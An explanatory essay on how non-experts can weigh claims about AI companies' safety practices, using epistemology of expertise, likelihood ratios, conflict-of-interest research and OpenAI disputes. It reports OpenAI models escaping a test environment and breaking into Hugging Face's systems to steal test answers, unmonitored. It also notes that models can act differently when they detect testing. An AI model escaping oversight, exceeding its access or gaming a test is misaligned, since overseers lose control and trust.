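# How non-experts can judge competing claims about safety practices at AI companies

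## The problem of choosing between experts without being one

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish accounts of how they keep their systems safe. Current and former employees and outside researchers often contradict those accounts. In a typical dispute, a company releases a new model and says that its safeguards are sound. An engineer who worked on the safeguards resigns and says that managers cut the testing short and overruled the people who objected. The company answers that the engineer saw only part of the work. A legislator on a technology committee must then decide whether to call a hearing, support a bill or do nothing. The legislator has never trained a model and could not interpret the test results even if given them.

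Journalists and their readers face the same difficulty. They cannot settle the matter by examining the model, so they have to ask, at least in part, which speaker is more credible. Socrates considers much the same question in Plato's *Charmides*, where he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one.

### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its modern form in *Experts* (2001). A novice hears two people contradict each other on a question in a field the novice does not know. Both present themselves as experts, and Goldman calls them putative experts because the novice does not know whether either of them is one. The novice lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to decide. Goldman asks whether the novice can still have good grounds for believing one of them more than the other.

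Goldman defines an expert, regardless of reputation, as someone who has far more true beliefs about a field than most people do, has enough of them to meet some minimum, and can work out true answers to new questions. The minimum excludes people who only avoid a few popular errors about a subject nobody understands. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, which covers anyone who knows the evidence and the state of the debate thoroughly, even if their own conclusions are wrong. The weaker sense often applies in a dispute, since two people who contradict each other cannot both be right.

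In *Experts*, a later essay with the same title, Grundmann objects that having true beliefs is not enough to make someone an expert. He imagines Max, who knows no mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who immediately answers any question he asks. Max can give true answers to almost any question in mathematics without being a mathematician. Grundmann would therefore reserve the word "expert" for people who have more of the evidence than most, reason from it better than most, and do so well enough in absolute terms. A spokesperson for an AI company can easily be in Max's position. The spokesperson's statements may be accurate, but only because the engineers who briefed them were right.

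Scientists judge each other partly by using their own opinions. A chemist who hears a colleague get three familiar things wrong will doubt a fourth claim. Novices cannot do this because they have either no opinions about the field or none worth relying on. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror has no idea who did it but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Similarly, a legislator can ask whether the engineer who resigned worked on the tests in question, and until when.

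The philosopher John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), had been less hopeful. He thought it rational, and in a complex society unavoidable, to rely on experts whose reasons one does not have and perhaps could not follow. Even experts do this. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. In a 1991 paper he called such trust "at least partially blind" and then, as Goldman points out, dropped the qualification and called it blind. If the trust is blind, a layperson has no rational way to choose between two experts who disagree. Hardwig granted that unless there is some way to rank the experts, the layperson must suspend belief or settle the matter on a basis that is not rational.

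As an exception, Hardwig allowed that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thought such objections weigh more when a layperson raises them than when a peer does, because peers can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. Goldman's answer to Hardwig in effect greatly extends this exception. The novice lacks the expert's reasons for the conclusion, but may have other reasons to think that one expert's grounds are better than the other's.

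It matters a good deal to legislators whether Goldman is right, because they cannot avoid a decision by suspending belief. A committee that takes no action has still made a decision that affects both the company and its critics.

### Esoteric and exoteric claims

Novices can check some of what experts say. Goldman calls a claim esoteric if only someone with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can tell, either now or later. "Our safeguards would stop a determined attacker" is esoteric, whereas "We published the test results on the day of release" is exoteric because a novice can check it online.

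Some esoteric claims are opaque because of their vocabulary, but others use only ordinary words and non-experts still cannot check them. The claim that a model could not help an amateur make a nerve agent is easy to understand, but hardly anyone can find out whether it is true.

Claims can also move from one class to the other. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it today, but anyone there will be able to check it on the day. Similarly, a company's assurance before release that nobody will get round its safeguards is esoteric when the company gives it, but a week later everyone may be able to see that it is false. This shift allows a novice to test an expert by waiting and comparing what the expert said with what happened.

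### The cues open to a novice

A cue, in what follows, is any feature of a speaker or a claim that a novice can observe and that may indicate whether the claim is true. Goldman lists five sources of them, without saying that the list is complete:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's;
- agreement from other putative experts;
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, among which he counts credentials such as degrees and professional posts;
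- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

He thinks track records may be the best of these, though novices can't often get them. His overall verdict is mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

The political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is much more confident. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) addresses the worry that citizens cannot do their part in a democracy if public policy rests on science they cannot assess. She argues that they can judge whom to believe, and she sets out criteria for doing so under four headings.

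Her first criterion is expertise, which she ranks on eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, scientists trained in other fields are a little higher, and those who publish regularly in the field and whose work others in it build on are near the top. She judges honesty mostly by warning signs: money from someone with a stake in the claim, past fraud, cherry-picked data, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. She defines epistemic responsibility as accountability to other inquirers. People fail at it when they avoid peer review, or when they keep repeating a claim that others have publicly refuted without replying to the refutation. A layperson can often notice the repetition without being able to judge the science. The last criterion is consensus, which she would have laypeople assess through reviews of the published literature, surveys of experts, and statements by bodies such as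 national academies of science.

Anderson says that applying these criteria is "easy for anyone of ordinary education with access to the Web". She takes ordinary education to mean high school, and access to mean what turns up in the first few results of a simple search. She tests the criteria on climate change, starting from Wikipedia, and soon finds a survey in which 97% of climatologists actively publishing on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. She concedes that many Americans had not drawn the obvious conclusion. The share who believed that most scientists think the world is warming fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. She blames misleading news coverage, people mixing mainly with those who share their politics, and a habit of trusting experts whose findings suit one's values. She thinks the public is able to judge experts but not inclined to,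 whereas the philosopher Neil Levy has argued that novices cannot use such criteria reliably.

Grundmann's position is somewhere between theirs. He thinks a layperson's one sound procedure is to treat membership of the scientific community as a sign of minimal expertise and then follow the agreement within that community. He considers other cues marginal and discounts skill in debate almost entirely, because a quack may have as much of it as a genuine expert. So the philosophers who think novices can choose between experts disagree about which cues to rely on, and the best cues may well differ from one kind of dispute to another.

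### How much a cue is worth

Probability theory offers a way to compare cues, and Goldman uses it to work out what an expert's word adds. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

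Suppose a former employee alleges that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. The legislator at first puts the odds that this is true at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and asks the company for the date of the test. The company declines to give it. If companies that skipped a test would decline 60% of the time, and companies that ran it would decline 20% of the time, perhaps out of a habit of confidentiality, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives new odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The refusal should substantially raise the legislator's estimate, but the allegation is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

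Suppose the company also says that it takes safety extremely seriously. If 95% of companies would say this whether or not they had skipped the test, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A cue that appears equally often with true and false claims doesn't help tell them apart, even if it appears with nearly all the true ones.

These percentages are invented, and in a real dispute nobody knows the true ones. The ratio is still useful because anyone estimating it has to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false, a question people tend to skip.

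### What "safety practices" covers

The phrase "safety practices" covers several activities that have little in common except their purpose. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Before release, testers try to establish what the model can do, such as whether it could help with a cyberattack, and whether its safeguards hold against attempts to defeat them. Companies also run models internally, sometimes before the public can use them, and monitor what the models do there. Security means protecting models from theft and sabotage. Protection for staff who object concerns whether employees can raise a concern, with managers or with outsiders, and keep their jobs.

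The people who speak publicly about safety practices at AI companies are mostly executives, press officers, current and former company researchers, academics and campaigners. Outside assessors, who examine a company's models or practices but are not employed by it, also comment. One is METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Each of these groups sees a different part of the work. An engineer on the testing team may know exactly how one test went but nothing about security, and an outside assessor may know only what the company chose to share.

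Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, describe how little of this outsiders can verify. They advocate independent certification, so a bleak picture helps their case, but the particulars are easy to follow. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and no independent party confirms the contents. Tests before release capture a single moment, and more capable models are increasingly able to detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A company can also shrink or dissolve an internal team with little notice to outsiders. Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, for instance, and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division.

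A novice might easily overlook that a company gives material to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors when it documents its model's weaknesses, and avoids doing so when it says little. A long list of admitted flaws is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The model may have more flaws, or the company may have looked harder and been more candid, and a reader cannot tell which from the length of the list.

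### Public and expert confidence in AI companies

Most Americans are already inclined to disbelieve AI companies. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 8% said a great deal or quite a bit, 25% said some, and 59% said not too much or none. The figures were almost the same in August 2024 (8%, 24% and 59%). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in which nearly three in four said that technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm.

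AI experts trust AI companies hardly more than the public does, so ignorance of the subject probably doesn't explain the public's distrust. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence that companies would handle the technology responsibly, compared with 59% of the public.

These opinions are about companies in general, so in a particular dispute they can only inform a starting estimate of who is right. Someone who thinks AI companies are careless will be more inclined to believe the engineer who resigned, and may be right to. But they would be just as inclined to believe a false allegation against the same company, so their opinion can't help them tell true allegations from false ones. Legislators also have reason for humility, since 67% of respondents in the February survey had little or no confidence in the US government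 to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. But 86% of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

### How AI companies differ from climate science

Climate change is the usual example in this literature, and it is a relatively easy case for non-experts. The evidence is public, thousands of scientists have studied it for decades, and most of them do not work for a company whose product is being judged. Disputes about safety at AI companies lack all of these advantages to some degree.

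Secrecy is the most obvious difference. When Anderson looked for a consensus on climate, she could point to a review of published papers in which 75% endorsed or took for granted that humans are changing the climate and none rejected it. No such literature exists on whether a given company ran a given test. The company holds the records and decides who sees them. Many of the disputed claims are therefore not esoteric in Goldman's sense, since any literate person with the right emails could tell whether managers overruled the testing team. Anderson's test of responsibility also becomes harder to apply. She counts it against scientists if they withhold data for no good reason, but an AI company may have a good reason, since a full account of how testers broke its safeguards would help others break them. The company may also use that reason as an excuse, and outsiders would struggle to tell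 the difference.

The field is also young. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe its practices as largely voluntary and without a common standard, so two competent people can disagree about what would have been an adequate test. Track records are correspondingly limited. Aviation has mandatory incident reporting, and the drug industry has monitoring for adverse effects after a medicine goes on sale, but as of July 2026 the United States had no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI system failures. The European Union has begun to require reports of serious incidents, starting with general-purpose models that it considers a systemic risk.

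The hardest difference to overcome may be that so many of the experts work for the parties to the dispute. A layperson judging climate claims could discount researchers with oil-industry funding and still consult nearly the whole field, but the people who know most about an AI company's safeguards work for it or used to. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole research community is much harder for a novice to detect than one person's bias, because the colleagues who confirm a claim and vouch for its author have the same bias. This is also a problem for Grundmann's procedure. He trusts scientists as a body because science at its best is open to everyone, competitive and independent of outside motives, and he says laypeople should stop deferring when they find that it is not. A company's private research on its own product does not meet those conditions, however able and honest the researchers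 are.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment about scientific theories until the experts reach a consensus. Applied to disputes about AI companies, this advice would leave the legislator with no opinion on most of them, possibly for years. But an allegation that a company cut a test short concerns an event with a date, paperwork and witnesses, so establishing it may not require a scientific consensus.

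## Split the allegation into claims and check what can be checked

Suppose the engineer who resigned says, "They promised a month of testing and stopped after a week. That was nowhere near enough, and someone is going to get hurt. They did it to beat a rival's launch." This allegation contains four kinds of claim, and a novice can check some much more easily than others.

| Kind of claim | In the engineer's complaint | What a novice can do |
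|---|---|---|
| What someone did or promised | The company promised a month of testing and stopped after a week | Compare the published promise with dated records of the work |
| Whether it was adequate | A week was nowhere near enough | Compare it with a published standard, if there is one, or else rely on experts |
| What will happen | Someone is going to get hurt | Wait and see, if the prediction is definite enough to fail |
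| Why someone acted | Managers wanted to beat a rival | Look for messages written at the time |

Non-experts can usually check claims about what a company did or promised without technical knowledge. The promise may be in a safety framework, a press release, a contract or testimony to a legislature, and a system card or an internal email may show what the company did next. The date matters as much as the wording, because companies revise their policies and the version online today may not be the one that applied at the time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has a version number, a date and a list of changes from the previous version. If the company has the only copy of a record, the non-expert should ask for it.

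Judging whether a safety practice is adequate usually takes an expert. A novice can't tell whether a week is long enough to test a model, but may be able to tell whether the company did the testing it said it would do. Critics of AI companies often ask the second question instead of the first, which is sensible as long as everyone remembers that the two are different. A company can fully keep a weak promise, or fall short of an ambitious one and still be more careful than its rivals.

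A prediction is worth checking only if it could turn out wrong. "Someone is going to get hurt" has no date and no definition of harm, so nothing that happens could refute it. Motives are even harder to check, because even a full set of documents may not reveal them, but the other claims rarely depend on the motive. For example, the claim that the company stopped testing after a week can be true even if it stopped because a server broke.

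Splitting the company's reply in the same way shows which of the claims it answers. "We take safety extremely seriously" is about motive, and "the model is safe" is about adequacy. A company could say both without denying that it stopped after a week.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A dispute in May 2024 shows how much a careful reader can work out from such replies. It took less than a week to resolve, mainly because it was about the contents of a document.

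On May 17, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. She wrote that she had seen the agreement. In a passage Willison (2024) quoted that day, she wrote that it lasted for life and prohibited people from even acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

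A spokesperson told Vox that people would not lose equity for declining to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this as a policy change, so she asked whether it was. The spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

A careful reader could already conclude that the agreement probably existed. Piper had described a specific document that any departing employee would recognize, and OpenAI had not denied that it was real. OpenAI's assurance covered only how it would use its power over people's equity, which was consistent with having that power. Its answer to Piper's follow-up question would have been equally true whether the policy had changed that morning or never changed. Nobody outside the company could yet say whether OpenAI had ever taken anyone's equity.

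The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded the main point. In a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, he wrote that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and that it should never have been there. He also said that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. That is compatible with Vox's report that people *could* lose their equity, and a threat may keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out.

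In his post, Altman also made a new claim about what he had known: "i did not know this was happening and i should have." On May 18 there was little evidence for or against it.

Within days, leaked documents showed that OpenAI had pressured departing employees to sign or risk losing vested equity, as Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) recounted. Altman's signature was on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. This makes it more likely, though perhaps not much more, that he knew about the provision. He would almost certainly have signed the documents if he had known, but he could easily have signed them without knowing, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. An email explaining the provision to him would have been much stronger evidence.

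According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI wrote to its former employees on May 23 to say that it had not canceled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticize the company.

So Vox was right about what the documents contained. Both sides came to agree that the provision was wrong. The claim that OpenAI never used it rests largely on the company's word, although if people had lost equity, most would now be free to say so. Whether Altman knew is unresolved.

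The agreements also made former employees' silence very weak evidence that they were satisfied, because people who stood to lose millions of dollars by speaking would have been quiet even if they had criticisms. A journalist in early 2024, before the agreements became public, might have noticed how few former employees criticized OpenAI and mistaken this for good evidence that few had anything to criticize.

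### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed table

The exit agreements became easy to judge once the documents were public. In a later dispute, also about OpenAI, the relevant document had been public all along, but the two sides interpreted it differently.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

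The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that the framework required safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to protect against misalignment, which here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. SB 53, a California law in force since January, requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. OpenAI could therefore be fined millions of dollars for breaking a promise in the framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

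The disputed wording is in a table that describes the risk at each danger level in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the risk column, in a sentence that begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", OpenAI warns that a model able to get around the company's controls could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is, roughly, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

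OpenAI reads the sentence in the risk column as a condition on the safeguards, so that a model needs them only if it has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. It says GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. In the system card, the company said it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

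Non-experts can check several of the claims in this dispute by reading. The requirement concerns the use of a model inside the company, which is easy to miss in coverage of a public release. What OpenAI had in place is also less disputed than one might expect. It had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report that internal deployment risks would call for. If the critics are right about what the framework required, OpenAI has come close to admitting that it fell short.

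The framework can be interpreted either way, and each side can find support elsewhere in the document. A second table covers long-range autonomy itself and calls for a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked category. Critics can point out that GPT-5.3-Codex was being treated as High, and OpenAI can answer that the row applies only to models with long-range autonomy.

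OpenAI can also point to the framework's procedure for choosing safeguards, which starts from the ways a risk could arise in the planned deployment. One of the framework's sample arguments for why a misaligned model would be harmless is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. But under the framework, OpenAI should measure how well its safeguards work, and it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

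A non-expert can look for interpretations of the passage written before anyone had a stake in its meaning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, summarized the table as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of models with High cybersecurity capability, and added "probably". This gives the critics some support, since it shows that their reading was a natural one ten months before the dispute. The "probably" suggests that the text was not entirely clear even then.

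The timing of OpenAI's clarification is little evidence of bad faith. The company explained what it had meant in the same document that announced the first model to which the rule might apply, but a company that had honestly overlooked the ambiguity would probably have noticed it then too. The critics have a stronger argument that OpenAI should have clarified the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, noted that SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, so OpenAI could have amended its framework first.

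Whether the model had long-range autonomy is an esoteric question, and the evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on a computer network, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But when the security company Irregular gave it a set of challenges that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack, it solved none. A novice can see that these results conflict but can't say how much autonomy is enough.

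### What has happened since the allegation

In July 2026 two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped a closed test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards were now required even on OpenAI's reading.

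In August, OpenAI conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

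This is strong evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate in July. It is much weaker evidence about February, because GPT-5.3-Codex was an earlier model and may not have had its successors' abilities. The break-in at Hugging Face also can't establish the intended meaning of a table written in April 2025. It does give readers more reason to doubt OpenAI the next time it judges that a model lacks some dangerous ability.

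OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

California announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued the company in November. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

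The lawsuit is another allegation, so it doesn't prove that the Midas Project was right. It also grew out of the breach, not the wording of the table. The February dispute appears to be unresolved as of early December 2026. Legislators who want to avoid a repetition can still learn from it that a law requiring companies to follow their own frameworks will be unclear wherever those frameworks are unclear.

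### Leaving the page

In both cases, a reader had to find the documents behind a news story and know whose account of them to trust. Most people, including some who evaluate documents professionally, are not very good at this.

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Reading Less and Learning More*, observed ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they judged live websites and searched for information. One task involved the American Academy of Pediatrics, which is the main professional body, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many of the historians went by superficial features such as fonts and footnotes, and some decided that the breakaway group was more reputable. Footnotes are a reasonable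 sign of quality in scholarly publishing, where editors and reviewers check citations, but anyone can add them to a website.

The fact-checkers were not fooled. They skimmed the page, left it, and opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organization behind it, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The historians and students tended to read vertically, staying on the page and studying it from top to bottom. The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility* reports that the fact-checkers were also choosier about which links they opened. When asked to find out who had paid for a lawsuit in California, they quickly found credible answers.

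Readers who leave the page to check a claim also need to search well. Stanford News (2017) reported that even the historians and students who did read laterally often failed to put quotation marks around a phrase they wanted to find. Without quotation marks, a search for the disputed sentence about long-range autonomy returns many pages about autonomous machines in general.

The study included only ten fact-checkers, too few to estimate precisely how much better they are, and they had years of practice. Researchers have since studied whether other people can learn the method. The Digital Inquiry Group lists several studies by Wineburg, McGrew and their colleagues, including a trial with university students and an online course in which college students learned to evaluate internet sources. In a separate national project, eleven American colleges and universities taught lateral reading, and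 one of them made it part of several sections of a required civics course. These projects are encouraging evidence that ordinary students can learn the habit. They are less informative about disputes like the ones above, because a classroom exercise usually has a known answer and the facts about a website's sponsor are usually public.

Lateral reading is most useful when the speaker is unfamiliar. A legislator who receives a report on AI safety from an institute with an impressive name should find out who runs and funds it before reading the report. Doing the same for OpenAI would add little, since OpenAI is already well known. Knowing who is behind a claim also doesn't show whether it is true. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a reader could get from the news story to the framework and the system card with a few searches, but would then have to compare two columns of a table word by word.

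A news article that quotes a company and its critic may establish only what each of them said. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) cites research suggesting that reporters often rely on their sources without verifying what they say. He also quotes the media scholar Matt Carlson, who argues that attributing a claim to someone lets a journalist pass the burden of proof to that person. Articles can also change after publication in ways that affect how contested a claim appears. On the day it published Nolan's story on GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's denial higher up.

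### Asking a chatbot about its maker

Many people will skip all of this and ask a chatbot. Time mentions that people are starting to treat language models as experts. A chatbot can find a framework and explain its vocabulary faster than most readers could, but it may be made by one of the parties to the dispute, since OpenAI trains ChatGPT and other AI companies train their own chatbots.

A company could bias its chatbot in its own favor on purpose, or by accident, for example by training it on more of the company's explanations than of its critics' replies. Asking a chatbot whether it is biased tells a user very little, because a biased chatbot and an unbiased one may well give the same answer. A competitor's chatbot may not help either, since the competitor might gain if the allegation were true.

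Using a chatbot to find documents is safer than asking it for a verdict. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a reader could ask for the exact wording of the requirement, the date of the version and where the wording appears, then open the document to confirm them. The chatbot may get the wording wrong or not know about events after its training, but a novice can catch these errors.

For questions of interpretation, a user can give an AI model both columns of the table with the company's name removed and ask for the best argument for each reading. They can then repeat the question with a rival's name and see whether the answer changes. The test is imperfect because the model may recognize the text, but a large change is still a good reason to disregard its opinion. Getting the same answer both times does not show that the opinion is correct.

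## Weigh what each speaker stands to gain or lose

A novice who has read every available document may still have to decide how far to believe the people involved, most of whom have something at stake. Executives own shares in the company they are defending, and campaign groups raise money by warning about it. Goldman takes the commonsense view that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the rival more. He gives the example of a witness whom defendants regularly hire to testify in lawsuits, who has an economic reason to testify strongly every time but may still be sincere.

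Novices can often find out what someone's interests are. It is harder to know how much to discount what an interested person says.

### How far money shifts conclusions

Medicine offers the best evidence, because researchers can compare many studies of similar products and see who paid for each. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who in 1999 compared economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

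Companies may have sponsored analyses mainly of drugs they already expected to do well, so the gap doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind. Either way, about 95% of company-sponsored studies avoid an unfavorable conclusion. When another one does, the result is weak evidence for the drug because a reader could have predicted it from the sponsorship alone.

The usual effect is probably smaller. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results on whether the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions overall. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second.

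They also found that the sponsored studies were no sloppier by the usual standards, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including framing the question and choosing which results to report. An AI company could likewise test carefully whether its safeguards stop amateurs, never test them against skilled attackers, and report the results accurately. A non-expert who checked only whether the company had done the test properly would not notice the missing test.

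The most extreme figures come from tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, authors with ties to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking is harmless. That figure is an odds ratio, which most readers will take to mean more than it does. Of the reviews by authors with industry ties, 94% reached that conclusion, compared with 13% of the others, a rate about seven times as high. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so many readers could have discovered the connection only by looking up the authors.

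Interests distort some kinds of work more than others. In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) were uncertain whether authors' financial conflicts affect the results of systematic reviews, which follow a set method for finding and combining studies. They still advise readers to use reviews by authors without such conflicts when possible, and otherwise to treat the conclusions with skepticism.

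### What people do with a disclosed interest

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, on the theory that listeners will then allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this theory in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They paid students for accurately estimating the value of coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jar up close and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the resulting estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

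Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when listeners did not know about the conflict, and about $24 when they did. Listeners who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough, and their estimates still rose by more than a dollar. Disclosure helped the advisers and hurt the listeners. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may also feel freer to do so after giving fair warning.

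Later experiments had more mixed results. The title of Ismayilov and Potters's 2013 study summarizes its finding: *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that mandatory disclosure led many advisers to avoid conflicts of interest when they had the choice. A coin-jar experiment is also a poor model of public life, where a company that exaggerates may face consequences later.

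Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or change their minds later. Legislators often meet lobbyists in person, so they would do well to wait until the next day to decide after a company discloses its interests. It may also help to write down an estimate before the meeting, since the students with the coin jar had little to compare with the adviser's figure.

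### Statements against interest and costly signals

If people usually say what suits them, a statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more attention. American courts normally exclude hearsay, but they can admit a statement by someone who cannot testify if it was so contrary to the speaker's interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

A statement can go against the speaker's interest without being much of a sacrifice. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who holds about $700,000 of equity in the company and says that the company is overvalued. He would lose money if investors believed him, but his remark probably cost him very little, because one former employee's opinion hardly affects the price of so large a company.

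A costly signal is an act that would be a burden to someone who did not believe what they were saying. The economist Michael Spence explained the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. If less able people find studying so hard that a degree isn't worth the trouble, having one is evidence of ability, even if the graduate learned nothing useful.

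The sacrifice must therefore be greater for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. Giving up shares in an AI company partly meets this condition. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years has little use for the shares, while someone who doesn't expect this would be giving up a lot of money.

### Sincerity and accuracy

If a speaker gives something up to make a claim, that can be good evidence that they believe it, but their belief is usually much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

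Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will lose control of one of its models within five years. Even the company's researchers find this hard to predict. If it is going to happen, 60% of them expect it, and if it isn't, 40% still do. Overall, there is a 44% chance that any given researcher expects it.

One of the researchers then resigns, gives up valuable shares and warns the public. Suppose that 10% of researchers who expect the disaster would do this, but only 1% of those who don't, perhaps because they want attention or have fallen out with a manager. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the probability that this researcher really expects the disaster rises from 44% to 89%.

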